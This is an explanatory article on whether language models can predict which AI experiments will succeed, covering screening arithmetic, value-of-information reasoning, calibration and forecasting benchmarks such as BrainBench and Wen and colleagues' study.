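# Research intuition in AI systems: predicting which experiments will succeed, and what it yields before AI surpasses the best researchers

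## What research intuition is and where it enters AI research

Research intuition is the ability to predict how an experiment will turn out before running it. In AI research, an experiment usually means training a model (a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules) and measuring how well it performs. Many promising ideas for a better model fail, and each trial occupies expensive chips for hours, days or weeks. A researcher who can identify the likely failures in advance saves computing power for better ideas.

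Researchers now ask whether AI systems can acquire this ability too. A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, might be able to predict the results of AI experiments. If it can, it could speed up AI research without extra hardware. It is harder to say how large the gain would be while the model's judgement is still worse than that of the best human researchers. The answer depends on where in the research process its predictions are used.

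### One cycle, from problem to result

Empirical AI research is a loop in which researchers pick a problem, think of ideas that might solve it, choose an experiment, write and run the code, interpret the result and start again. Hugging Face, a company that publishes open models and datasets, went through the whole loop when it chose the training text for SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

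Hugging Face started with the problem of building a strong model small enough to run on devices such as phones. Ben Allal, Lozhkov and colleagues (2025) argue in *SmolLM2* that the choice of training text matters more for small models than for large ones, because a small model has less room to memorise incidental facts. Choosing this problem used no computing power, and all the later work depended on it.

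The team then needed ideas about which training data to use. One candidate was FineWeb-Edu, a collection of 1.3 trillion tokens (word fragments) from web pages that an automatic filter had judged educational. Another was DCLM, with 3.8 trillion tokens, whose filter favoured pages resembling instructions and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The team could also mix the two. At this stage researchers have only their judgement to go on, and it can mislead them. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide to building the company's next model, SmolLM3, gives the example of scientific papers from arXiv, which look like ideal training text but can make a small model worse, probably because they are so specialised and their academic style is so narrow.

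Ben Allal and colleagues had to decide how small an experiment could be and still give results they could trust. The full training run, on 11 trillion tokens, cost about $250,000, too much to repeat for every candidate dataset. Instead, they trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 350 billion tokens from each candidate, keeping all other settings identical. Each of these controlled comparisons, called ablations, used about 3% as much text as the full run, or about $8,000 worth of training if cost is proportional to the amount of text.

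Smaller tests use less computing power but are less reliable. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off by training models of 14 sizes on 25 different text collections. Ranking the collections by the results of models with 150 million parameters correctly predicted which of two collections would be better at one billion parameters about 80% of the time. The smaller models needed roughly 2% of the computing power of the larger ones.

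The next stage is implementation, which means writing, debugging and running the code for an experiment. Almost all of the computing cost comes from this stage. Hugging Face's standard test for SmolLM3, which trained a one-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, took about a day and a half on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

Finally, someone has to interpret the results. Ben Allal and colleagues reported these percentage scores on six benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The bottom row is simple averaging.

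| Benchmark | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM | 60% FineWeb-Edu, 40% DCLM | 40% FineWeb-Edu, 60% DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 37.5 | 35.5 | 37.0 | 36.5 |
| ARC (school science) | 57.5 | 53.5 | 56.0 | 53.2 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 41.9 | 40.8 | 41.9 | 39.0 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.1 | 62.3 | 62.2 | 61.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday concepts) | 36.2 | 40.1 | 38.5 | 39.9 |
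| PIQA (physical common sense) | 76.2 | 76.9 | 76.4 | 75.7 |
| Average | 51.6 | 51.5 | 52.0 | 51.0 |

The two pure collections tie on average but win on different tests. The 60/40 mix scores slightly higher than both and the 40/60 mix slightly lower, which is odd if blending helps in general. Some of this may be noise, because Magnusson and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's score on a benchmark can vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of up to two points. Ben Allal and colleagues chose the 60/40 mix because it nearly matched FineWeb-Edu on the knowledge tests and came close to DCLM on the common-sense ones. That was a sensible choice, though the results in the table could also have supported a different one.

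Such tests use a lot of computing power, and the amount available for them is called experiment compute. For SmolLM3, Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations. Ablations and debugging together took 161,280 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), compared with 276,480 for the main training run. Exploration takes a much bigger share at the largest companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research computing in 2024, with only about a tenth going to the final training runs of released models. The rest was not all experiment compute, since it also paid for work such as generating artificial training text, and the estimate covers only one company in one year.

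An AI system that does research needs computing power both for its own thinking and for its experiments. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, a projection of how a leading company might divide its chips, assigns 5–10% to running the AI researchers and 35% to their experiments. Good predictions reduce the computing power needed for experiments.

### Narrow and broad definitions

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, use "research intuition" in the narrow sense of forecasting an experiment's outcome without running it. They turn it into a task with a definite right answer. The forecaster receives a research goal, stated as a set of benchmarks, and descriptions of two competing ideas, and must name the idea that wins on more of the benchmarks, regardless of which is more novel or exciting.

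Researchers more often talk about "research taste", which is broader than research intuition. In its broadest use, it covers all the intuitions and judgements that guide a project where no method gives the answer, such as which problem to work on, which strange results to pursue, which experiment would settle a question, and which finding to make the centre of the paper. It includes explicit reasoning from a theory of the subject as well as gut feeling.

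The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, defines research taste in its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) as skill at setting research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. The model treats coding as a separate skill that lets a project implement experiments faster. A narrower term, experimental taste, covers designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them after someone has chosen the problem.

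In practice, people do not keep research intuition and research taste separate. *TastyBench*, a proposed test of research taste in language models, is meant to measure whether models can predict that an approach will yield insights or improvements before anyone tries it. That ability is much closer to what Wen and colleagues call research intuition than to taste in the broad sense. To interpret a claim that an AI system has good taste, readers need to know what the researchers measured.

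At least three abilities hide under the word, and a person or a system can be good at one and poor at another.

Predicting a result is the simplest to state. Will FineWeb-Edu or DCLM produce the better model?

Choosing the most informative experiment requires such predictions and also an estimate of the value of information, which is how much an experiment's result is expected to improve later decisions. Suppose a team would pick FineWeb-Edu by default and puts the probability that this is right at *p*. If a wrong pick would cost the team *L*, even a perfectly reliable test is worth at most (1 − *p*) × *L*. With an illustrative *L* of $100,000, such a test is worth $1,000 at *p* = 0.99, far less than the roughly $16,000 that two ablations cost, so the team should skip it if that confidence is justified. At *p* = 0.5 the test is worth $50,000, and the team should run it.

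The choice of benchmark also matters. Magnusson and colleagues found that the ARC Easy benchmark could rank text collections using 100,000 times less computing power than the full-size models needed, whereas BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was almost useless for ranking them until the models were full-sized. A researcher could know which benchmark to use without having any idea which collection will win. *Research is exploration*, a comment on the AI Futures model, makes this side of the work central and treats research as trying things to gain information.

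Choosing a problem that matters is a different skill from forecasting results. Hugging Face observes that many training projects failed because somebody decided to train a model they did not need, not because of a technical fault. Even perfect forecasts of how every data mixture would perform would not have prevented these failures. Problem choice is also much harder to check, because no benchmark shows whether a question was worth asking, whereas one can eventually show which text collection was better. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) therefore tests whether models can judge research proposals by measuring their agreement with the preferences of experienced researchers.

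### What the ability amounts to in a model

In an AI system, research intuition is a learned mapping from a description of an experiment to a forecast of its result. For Wen and colleagues, the input is a goal and two ideas for reaching it, and the output is the idea expected to win. This definition doesn't require the system to explain its forecast.

The training procedure that Wen and colleagues used shows how little explanation research intuition can involve. They further trained GPT-4.1, a language model from OpenAI, on 6,000 pairs of ideas from published papers, each labeled with the winning idea. This greatly improved its forecasts on later papers. They also tried training it on its own written reasoning, keeping only what reached the right answer, but this brought no improvement. They call the finished system a black box and say they cannot rule out that it relies partly on superficial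 features of the descriptions.

How much the reasons behind a forecast matter depends on how the forecast is used. A team deciding which of two runs to launch first can manage without reasons, as long as the forecasts hold up on new cases. But when a run has just failed, the team wants to know why, and a forecast alone is little help.

Human researchers are similar in some ways. An experienced researcher often senses that an idea is a dead end well before being able to say why. This intuition comes from practice, which is slow because feedback is scarce. A small experiment may produce results within hours or days, but finding out whether a whole research direction was good can take months or years. To learn more from the work they do, researchers write down a prediction before each experiment and review the ones they got wrong. They also guess what a mentor will advise before asking, then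 work out why the mentor disagreed, and they read a paper's method and try to predict its results. Even so, they tend to become confident in their judgment long before it is accurate.

A language model can partly overcome this shortage. Wen and colleagues' 6,000 training pairs far outnumber the hundred-odd ablations behind SmolLM3, and a model can be trained on all of them in one run. But published papers are a biased sample because researchers seldom write up ideas that failed. The lessons also go out of date. *Research is exploration* raises the question of how fast taste loses its value as a field advances, and nobody yet has a good estimate.

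### Why judgement became the pressing question

For a long time, implementation was the slow part of the research cycle. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, reported hour-long interviews with eight AI researchers and engineers. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses are vital to a project, though their accounts suggested these take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming, and all expected automation over the following five years to concentrate on implementation, leaving hypotheses and the analysis of results mostly to people. They disagreed widely about how fast this would happen, but much less about which tasks would be hard to automate.

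One of Owen's interviewees thought that an AI agent able to carry out well-defined experiments would save 60% of their working time. Another put the saving at "hours or days in a multi-month project". Both were guesses from a very small group. If the larger one is right, a researcher could take on two and a half times as many projects, but the supply of chips would not grow to match. Coding agents now do much of the work the interviewees had in mind, so more experiments are ready to run than the hardware can handle, and a person or an AI system has to choose among them. Three of the eight interviewees had already suggested that computing power might hold automation back, because laboratories might prefer to use it for experiments and larger models rather than for running the agents.

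Implementation and judgement can't be fully separated, and the interviews give two good reasons why. The first is that when an agent tries a new model design and reports failure, someone has to judge whether the design is bad or the code has a mistake, and that depends on how far they trust the implementation. The second, from another interviewee, is that writing the code oneself and noticing every decision along the way is part of understanding a new idea. If that is right, researchers who hand over the coding lose some judgement.

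People still disagree about the judgement half. Epoch AI's *Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. It makes especially fine distinctions among tasks that call for taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a particular training recipe, because people disagree about them.

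An AI system with useful but imperfect intuition would yield bounded research output, meaning real results at a limited rate. That limit depends on experiment compute, since even a well-chosen experiment has to run, and on the supply of findable ideas and the quality of the system's judgement. The output can also be limited in scope. In Wen and colleagues' task, a person supplies the goal before the forecaster sees either idea, and at Hugging Face, people had decided that the world needed a better small model before anyone compared two collections of text. A system confined to such questions could answer thousands of them correctly without determining whether the small model was worth building.

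## Why predicting results saves experiments

The case for prediction as the key skill in AI research starts from the shortage of compute for experiments. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, point out that a language model can propose ideas much faster than training runs can test them, so a research agent has to reserve its runs for the most valuable ideas. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) draws on more than 2,600 records of experiments that together used over 171,000 GPU-hours, an average of about 65 GPU-hours per record, or nearly three days on one GPU.

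In *TasteVal*, a benchmark in which one AI model designs experiments and a separate coding agent runs them, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) argue that a researcher with accurate forecasts can skip the predictable experiments and save computing power for the uncertain ones. A simpler policy is to test the ideas that are most likely to work. The two policies can lead to different experiments, but the second is easier to quantify.

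### Screening out likely failures

Suppose 5% of a team's candidate ideas would work. This share is called the base rate. If the team picks ideas at random, it needs 20 experiments per success on average.

Now the team uses a predictor that passes 70% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. Out of 1,000 ideas, 50 are good and 950 are bad, so the predictor passes 35 good ideas and 285 bad ones. The team runs 320 experiments and gets 35 successes, a success rate of 10.9%. Each success now takes about 9 experiments, so the team gets 2.2 times as many successes from the same chips.

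Screening requires more ideas, because the predictor rejects 15 of the 50 good ones. Each success now takes about 29 candidates instead of 20. If judging an idea is free, screening is worthwhile as long as generating nine more ideas costs less than running the eleven experiments they save. That condition is easy to meet when a language model supplies the ideas, at least until it starts to run out of good ones. Screening would be a bad choice for a team with only a dozen ideas and plenty of idle chips.

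Let *b* be the base rate, *t* the share of good ideas that the predictor passes, and *f* the share of bad ideas that it passes.

- Success rate among tested ideas = *tb* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))
- Gain over random testing = *t* / (*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*))
- Candidate ideas needed per success = 1 / (*tb*)

A perfect predictor has *t* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the gain is 1/*b*, or 20 times at a base rate of 5%. Every experiment then succeeds, and the gain can't be larger because each success still needs one experiment.

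The gain from an imperfect predictor has a much lower limit. As successes become rarer, the gain approaches *t*/*f*, which is 2.3 for the predictor in the example.

| Base rate | Gain if the predictor passes 70% of good and 30% of bad ideas | Gain with perfect prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 20% | 1.8 times | 5 times |
| 5% | 2.2 times | 20 times |
| 1% | 2.3 times | 100 times |

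When good ideas are rare, most of the benefit comes from rejecting bad ones. At a base rate of 5%, a predictor that passed every good idea and 30% of the bad ones would give a gain of only 3.0 times. A predictor that passed 70% of the good ideas could pass no more than about 3.7% of the bad ones if it were to reach a tenfold gain.

Noise also makes perfect prediction impossible. Jaffe and Sherburn re-ran 24 experiments nine times each with new random seeds. They estimate that even a forecaster who knew an experiment's true average score would be off by at least a fifth of the typical change between consecutive scores in a project.

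A predictor can often estimate how much an idea would help, as well as pass or reject it. Bansal and colleagues give a formula based on *R*², the share of variation that the forecasts and the actual results have in common. If both follow a bell curve, the top-ranked idea delivers on average √*R*² of the gain from the best idea, with both gains measured from the average idea. The best model they tested had an *R*² of 0.49, so its top-ranked idea would deliver about 70% of the available gain. In a pool of ten ideas, the best one should be about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the one this model ranks first about 1.1. These figures depend on the bell curve, which makes an idea vastly better than the rest unlikely.

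### An economic model of ranked search

In *Superhuman Science* (2022), the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl develop this argument more fully, with drugs and materials in mind. They model innovation as a search through a vast number of combinations, such as all the molecules that might bind to a protein. The AI in their model only ranks the combinations by their probability of success, and people still do the testing.

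In the basic version, *N* combinations remain untested and *G* of them would work. A success is worth 1, every test costs the same amount *c*, and the innovator wants the highest expected profit. Nobody can use a combination without testing it. A predictor learns from past successes and failures, then ranks everything that is left. Agrawal and his co-authors write the probability of success at rank *r* as:

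*p*(*r*) = 1 / (1 + *K* × exp(*β*(*r* − *G* − 1))), where *K* = (*N* − *G*)/*G*

*β* measures the quality of the predictor. At *β* = 0, the predictor can't distinguish between the combinations, so each has the base-rate probability *G*/*N* of working. As *β* grows, the probability rises at the top of the ranking and falls at the bottom, until the first *G* combinations are certain to work and all the others are certain to fail. The economists chose this curve because it is convenient, and a real predictor may not follow it.

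The innovator starts at the top of the ranking and keeps testing as long as *p*(*r*) is at least *c*. Suppose 50 of a million combinations work, and each test costs a fifth of what a success is worth. Without a predictor, each test has a 1 in 20,000 chance of success, so no test is worth running. With *β* = 0.2, the innovator runs 8 tests and expects 2.9 successes, for an expected profit of 1.3 times the value of a success. Raising *β* to 0.4 increases these figures to 29 tests, about 25 expected successes and an expected profit of 19.3 times the value of a success.

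Better prediction can increase the total amount of testing even as it reduces the tests needed per success, because more candidates become worth testing. An AI company whose models developed excellent research intuition might therefore keep its chips as busy as before, or want more of them.

However, if an innovator needs only one success and has to choose all the tests in advance, better prediction first raises the number of tests worth running and then lowers it. An extra test adds value only if all the others fail. Suppose again that a test costs 0.2, and that the leading candidates all have the same probability of success. At 25%, only one test is worth running, because a second would add just 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.19. At 50%, two are worth running, and at 90%, only one is.

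Often, though, the innovator can test one candidate at a time and stop at the first success. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) show in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery* that a better predictor then makes success more likely, shortens the search on average and raises expected profit, under two conditions. The innovator must keep the same maximum number of tests, and the predictor must raise the cumulative chance of success at every point up to that maximum. If the innovator responds by raising the maximum, the search could still get longer. When tests are slow enough, it is better to run several at once than one after another, even though some will turn out to be unnecessary.

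Agrawal and colleagues also add cheap screens between the prediction and the final test, and update the probability after each screen with the same formula as above. In AI research, a screen could be a small training run before a large one. Suppose the final test costs 0.2, so that without a screen, an idea needs at least a 20% chance of success to be worth pursuing. A screen that costs 0.01 and passes 70% of good ideas and 30% of bad ones lowers that threshold to about 11%. A screen with the same cost that passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones lowers it to about 4%, so better screens make more of the unlikely ideas worth pursuing.

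Expensive testing also limits what prediction can add. An innovator who wants every profitable success tests fewer candidates when tests cost more, so a better ranking helps less. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, extend the point to the whole research process. They write scientific productivity as the product of four terms, one each for generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs and testing. If productivity in testing halves, so does total productivity, however good the hypotheses are. They also expect human judgement to remain necessary where data are sparse, but their model assumes this rather than deriving it.

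The basic model suits a team with a long list of independent tweaks, each of which either helps or doesn't. It suits research less well when one result changes what the team believes about the next ten ideas. In the model, the innovator takes the predictor as given and never runs a test to improve it.

### Likely successes and informative tests

One objection to testing the ideas most likely to succeed is that a team learns nothing from an experiment whose result it already knows. On this view, a good researcher looks for the most informative experiment, which may well have a good chance of failing.

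The value of information becomes clear when the two policies lead to different choices. Suppose a team is preparing a large training run and considering two changes to the recipe. Each would save $100,000 if it works and waste $100,000 if it doesn't. The team has time for only one small test, which would settle whether one of the changes works.

| | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that it works | 90% | 40% |
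| Best decision without a test | Use it | Leave it out |
| Expected gain without a test | $80,000 | $0 |
| Expected gain with a test | $90,000 | $40,000 |
| Value of the test | $10,000 | $40,000 |

If the team tests A, which is more likely to succeed, and leaves out B, it expects to gain $90,000. If it instead uses A without testing it and tests B, it expects to gain $120,000.

If a change has probability *p* of working, gains *W* when it works and loses *L* when it fails, a perfectly reliable test is worth the smaller of *pW* and (1 − *p*)*L*. When *W* and *L* are equal, the test is worth most at *p* = 50% and nothing when the outcome is certain. However uncertain the outcome, a test is worth nothing if the team would make the same decision whatever the result.

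Which change to test depends on whether the team is willing to use one it hasn't tested. If it refuses to put untested changes into an expensive run, A is worth nothing until it passes a test. Testing A then adds $90,000 and testing B adds only $40,000, so the team should test A, the likelier success. The law holds drug companies to this rule, and Agrawal and colleagues build it into their model. They also consider relaxing it, so that the innovator could skip an intermediate screen once a prediction is reliable enough. Better forecasts can therefore weaken the case for testing likely winners, because the team can use those changes without testing them.

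An experiment can also be worth running for what it reveals about other ideas. Suppose a team can run six more experiments and has plenty of unrelated ideas, each with a 30% chance of working. Testing six of them yields 1.8 successes on average. The team also has an unusual idea with only a 20% chance, but if it works, five related ideas will each have a 60% chance. The team could test the unusual idea first, then use the other five experiments on the related ideas if it works or on the ordinary ones if it fails. This plan averages 2.0 successes (0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 1.5), even though it starts with the experiment least likely to succeed.

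Agrawal and colleagues discuss this trade-off as an extension of their sequential model. A candidate that is less likely to succeed may deserve an earlier test if the result would improve predictions about later candidates. *Superhuman Science* suggests testing near the threshold where a test is only just worth running, because better predictions there are most likely to change a decision. Another result adds little where success or failure is already nearly certain.

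We can state the objection more broadly by treating research as exploration. A team can learn faster by running more experiments (throughput), drawing more general lessons from each one (modelling efficiency), or choosing experiments that reveal more (exploration quality). Exploration quality depends on careful planning and on taste, meaning a learned feel for which experiments will be informative. Reasoning can improve the choice of experiments, and a good simulation can replace some of them, but even an exceptionally fast and careful thinker still has to find out the facts it doesn't know.

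Forecasting still matters, because every calculation in this section required probabilities to determine which experiment to run. A team that doesn't know whether B has a 40% chance or a 4% chance can't tell whether it is worth testing. The objection is to simply choosing the option with the highest probability, and it is much weaker against forecasting itself.

To choose the most informative experiment, a researcher needs to predict which idea will do better, and also to estimate how confident to be in that prediction, how large the difference will be and what else the result would teach. In the task that Wen and colleagues set, for example, the forecaster only names the better of two ideas.

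### Why calibration matters as well as accuracy

A forecaster is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often experiments succeed, so about 70% of the experiments it gives a 70% chance of success should succeed. Calibration alone doesn't help choose between ideas, because a forecaster that gives every idea the base rate of success is perfectly calibrated but can't rank them. A forecaster can also rank every idea correctly while giving probabilities that are far too high.

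If a team only has to choose which ten of a hundred ideas to test, ranking them is enough. Calibration matters when the team has to decide whether to test something at all, or when to stop.

Suppose again that each change gains or loses $100,000, and that a test costs $8,000. An overconfident forecaster gives change B a 5% chance of success when the true figure is 40%. The test then seems worth only $5,000, so the team skips it and gives up an expected net gain of $32,000. The same forecaster gives another change a 95% chance when the true figure is 70%. The test again seems worth only $5,000, so the team uses the change untested. Its expected gain is $40,000, when testing first would have raised that to $62,000, net of the test's cost. A measure of ranking accuracy would not detect this overconfidence, because the forecaster ranked the two changes correctly.

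Underconfidence leads a team to run experiments that aren't worth their cost. If the forecaster gives a 60% chance to a change that really has a 97% chance, the team pays $8,000 for a test worth $3,000. In this example, underconfidence costs less than overconfidence because the test is cheap compared with what is at stake. When each test takes weeks on a large cluster, underconfidence can cost more.

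Bansal and colleagues provide some evidence on whether language models correctly predict the size of an idea's effect. They asked five models to predict how much each of 269 ideas would change a score, and concluded that all five underestimate large changes. For ideas that improved the score by two standard deviations, the best model typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations, and the worst about 0.5.

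But even an ideal forecaster with limited information would show this pattern, because some of the largest changes are large for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and a sensible forecast of them will usually be too low. For a team using the forecasts, it is more useful to know how large a change turns out to be when a model predicts a certain size. Dividing *R*² by the slope of the line that relates predictions to actual changes gives an estimate from the published figures. For each unit of predicted change, the actual change is about 0.8 units for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model (0.49/0.61), and 0.6 for Kimi K3, the worst (0.13/0.21). Real changes were therefore smaller than the forecasts on average, so a team should scale the forecasts down rather than up.

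These forecasts predicted a score rather than giving a probability, so they don't show whether predictions made with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. *SciPredict* (2026), a test of forecasting in the natural sciences, compares stated confidence with accuracy. It also asks models and human experts whether each question can be answered from theory alone or needs a real experiment, then compares their accuracy on the two groups. A laboratory has to make the same judgement when deciding which experiments to skip.

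Human confidence isn't a dependable standard to measure AI against. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared experts' confidence with the correctness of 384 of their ratings of research in those fields. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 3.58 when they were right and 3.46 when they were wrong, too small a gap to rule out chance. Junior researchers, who gave many more ratings, showed a real but similarly weak relationship between confidence and correctness. Experts on AI experiments might be better at judging when they are right, since they get results back sooner.

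### When the rejected ideas are the valuable ones

In the screening example, every success had equal value. In research, a few successes can be worth more than all the others combined, and these may be the ones a predictor is most likely to reject. A predictor that learns from past experiments has little evidence for judging ideas that look unlike anything in its data.

Suppose that, of the 50 good ideas among the same 1,000, 45 are worth 1 each and five are breakthroughs worth 20 each. The predictor still passes 35 good ideas and 285 bad ones, but it rejects all five breakthroughs. The team runs these 320 experiments and gets results worth 35. If it had picked 320 ideas at random, it would have had only 16 successes on average, but their expected value would have been about 46. The predictor more than doubles the success rate but makes the research less valuable. In this example, random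 selection has the higher expected value whenever a breakthrough is worth more than about 13 ordinary successes.

A team can reduce this risk by asking for the probability and the size of a success separately. Agrawal and colleagues draw on a result by the economist Martin Weitzman about searching one option at a time. If a success is worth *v* and has probability *q*, and a test costs *c*, the searcher should first test the option with the highest *v* − *c*/*q*. Suppose each test costs 0.2, and one option has a 10% chance of yielding 10 while another has a 50% chance of yielding 2. Both have an expected value of 1, but the first scores 8 and the second 1.6. The 10% option should go first because a success would end the search with a much larger prize, while a failure would leave the other option available.

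This helps only if the predictor recognises that an unlikely idea would be valuable if it worked. When the predictor has misjudged a whole area, the team needs data from outside that area. Agrawal and colleagues observe that companies have good reason to concentrate on well-explored areas, where predictions are better and profits come sooner. Even a failed test in a little-explored area can benefit everyone by improving later predictions, but the company that paid for it captures only part of that benefit. In the economist Joshua Gans's model, AI does not consistently make research bolder or more cautious. Under some conditions, researchers advance in even steps and place each discovery exactly at the edge of what the AI can handle.

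A team also can't see when its predictor wrongly rejects a good idea, because it only runs the experiments the predictor approves. If it retrains the predictor only on those experiments, the predictor may keep rejecting the same kinds of good ideas. The remedy is to test some rejected ideas at random, but this takes a lot of computing power. In the example, only 15 of the 680 rejected ideas would work, so 100 such tests would turn up about two successes and have roughly an even chance of finding a breakthrough.

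## How well AI systems predict experimental results

The benefit of screening ideas depends on how often the predictor is right. Researchers measure this for language models by hiding the results of finished experiments and asking the models to predict them. One well-known early test came from neuroscience.

Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built BrainBench, a set of paired abstracts (the summaries at the top of scientific papers). One abstract in each pair is real. The other has the same background and methods but a different result, and Luo and colleagues kept it coherent so that it would not give itself away. The models didn't answer in words. The researchers computed the perplexity of each text, a measure of how improbable the text is according to the model:

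perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave token *i* after processing the earlier ones. The text with the lower perplexity counted as the model's answer. According to Times Higher Education's *AI better at predicting scientific results than humans* (2024), fifteen models averaged 81% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63%. The neuroscientists with the most expertise in the relevant subfield reached 66%.

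Later work makes this look less like scientific foresight. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained small models of an old design, GPT-2, on neuroscience papers with the text reversed. A model with 124 million parameters matched the experts, and one with 774 million beat them. The models learned which words tend to occur together in neuroscience papers, and that seems to be enough for BrainBench. Because they process abstracts backwards, they presumably don't follow the argument from method to result. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025), forward and backward models agreed more with each other than with the experts about which items were difficult.

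Models score much lower on *SciPredict*, a harder test than BrainBench, with 405 questions about experiments in physics, biology and chemistry drawn from studies published after March 2025. Models answered 14–26% of the questions correctly, and human experts answered about 20%. So the BrainBench result doesn't show that language models can forecast experiments in general. The closest equivalent for AI research is the study by Wen and colleagues.

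### Learning from published AI papers

Wen and colleagues collected papers from ten conferences on language processing, machine learning, computer vision and robotics to find thousands of past comparisons between two ideas, each with a known winner. Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted each paper's research goal, the methods it compared and the scores in its results tables, then wrote a description of each method without the scores. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and perhaps unfairly, so Claude based its description of each rival on the paper that introduced it.

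The researchers paired only ideas from the same paper, because two papers may use different data or settings. They dropped tied pairs and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks.

The researchers also had to stop the model from remembering the answers. The original training text of GPT-4.1, the model they trained, ends on June 1, 2024. Each of the 1,585 test pairs contains at least one idea published after that date, and the 6,000 training pairs come from before it. Sixteen students checked the test pairs against the original papers. In repeated checks of 400 examples, the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%.

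One of the finished system's two parts is a search tool that finds papers bearing on the two ideas or their components, summarises them and discards the irrelevant ones. It can retrieve only papers from before the cut-off. On a sample of 600 test pairs, the untrained GPT-4.1 scored 42.0% without the tool and 53.0% with it. When the tool supplied only abstracts, the score fell to 38.8%, because abstracts led the model to favour the older idea. The useful evidence about why a method works is apparently in the body of a paper, in details such as comparisons with specific rival methods.

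The other part is fine-tuning, which means training a model further on examples of one task, here the 6,000 earlier pairs with the retrieved summaries.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on winners |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.9% | 77.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 45.0% | 53.7% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning on the same training pairs, which suggests that the skill depends partly on what a model has already learned. GPT-3.5 Turbo is less capable, and its knowledge ends in September 2021. Wen and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1 benefited from stronger reasoning and more recent knowledge of AI research. If they are right, fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to forecast from what it already knows.

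After training only on those of its explanations that reached the right answer, GPT-4.1 scored about 48%, slightly below its untrained score. If the model is close to guessing, many of those explanations will have reached the right answer by luck. Filtering by answer doesn't remove their bad arguments, so the model learns to write more of them.

### What "no better than random" means

Language models often change their answer when two options swap places, so Wen and colleagues asked about each pair of ideas twice, once in each order, and gave credit only if the model picked the right idea both times. This rule changes what a guesser would score. The first three forecasters below know nothing about the ideas, and the fourth is hypothetical.

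| Forecaster | Right in both orders (the score) | Wrong in both orders | Answers conflict | Ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a new coin for each order | 25% | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Flips one coin per pair | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks the idea listed first | 0% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Has some skill but often wavers | 52% | 18% | 30% | 67% |

Ordinary accuracy is the share of right answers when each order counts separately, which equals the score plus half the share of conflicting answers.

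The paper describes untrained models as no better than random guessing, but GPT-4.1's 51.9% is consistent with either the second or the fourth row. Wen and colleagues don't report how often its answer changed with the order of the options, so its ordinary accuracy could be anywhere between 52% and 76%. The untrained models may have encoded a fair amount of information about which ideas work, but they were still poor predictors in practice because a team can't do much with advice that depends on the order of the options.

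The same arithmetic supports the claim that fine-tuning helped. The fine-tuned system's ordinary accuracy must be at least 77%, just above the highest the model could have reached without fine-tuning, so the training must have done more than make the answers consistent.

### The comparison with human experts

Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in language processing, five for each of five topics. The recruits judged 45 test pairs, spending about nine minutes on each, and each group of five answered by majority vote. The groups were right on 48.9% of the pairs, and the AI system was right on 64.4%.

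These percentages correspond to 22 correct answers out of 45 for the experts and 29 for the AI system. Two equally good forecasters whose mistakes were unrelated would differ by at least seven answers in about one in six such tests. The result favours the AI system, but it is weak evidence that language models generally beat experts at this task.

The scoring rule was stricter for the AI system than for the experts, so it doesn't explain the gap. The AI system answered twice per pair and lost credit whenever its answers conflicted. Each expert answered only once per pair, so an expert who guessed would average 50%.

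More surprisingly, the experts showed little skill. They agreed with their group's majority 75.1% of the time, but five people flipping coins would do so 69% of the time, because each person's vote helps form the majority. The researchers also picked the best expert on each topic after seeing the results. Together, these five experts got 27 pairs right, or 60.0%, only two fewer than the AI system. That score is no sign of skill, even allowing for some overlap between the experts' answers, because the best of five people guessing independently on nine pairs would average about 69%.

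These 45 pairs may also have been unusually hard, since the AI system did 13 percentage points worse on them than on the full test set. The experts had only a few minutes to judge a written description of someone else's method. A researcher choosing their next experiment knows the code and has seen earlier results, so the test probably understates how well good researchers can predict results in their own work.

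Wen and colleagues also tested their system on unpublished ideas. An earlier study had collected 35 ideas for better ways of prompting language models, about half from an AI system and half from human researchers. Other researchers then implemented them, spending more than 100 hours per idea on average. After removing ties, Wen and colleagues had 33 pairs, each matching a new idea with an existing method. Their system correctly predicted which would perform better in 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%).

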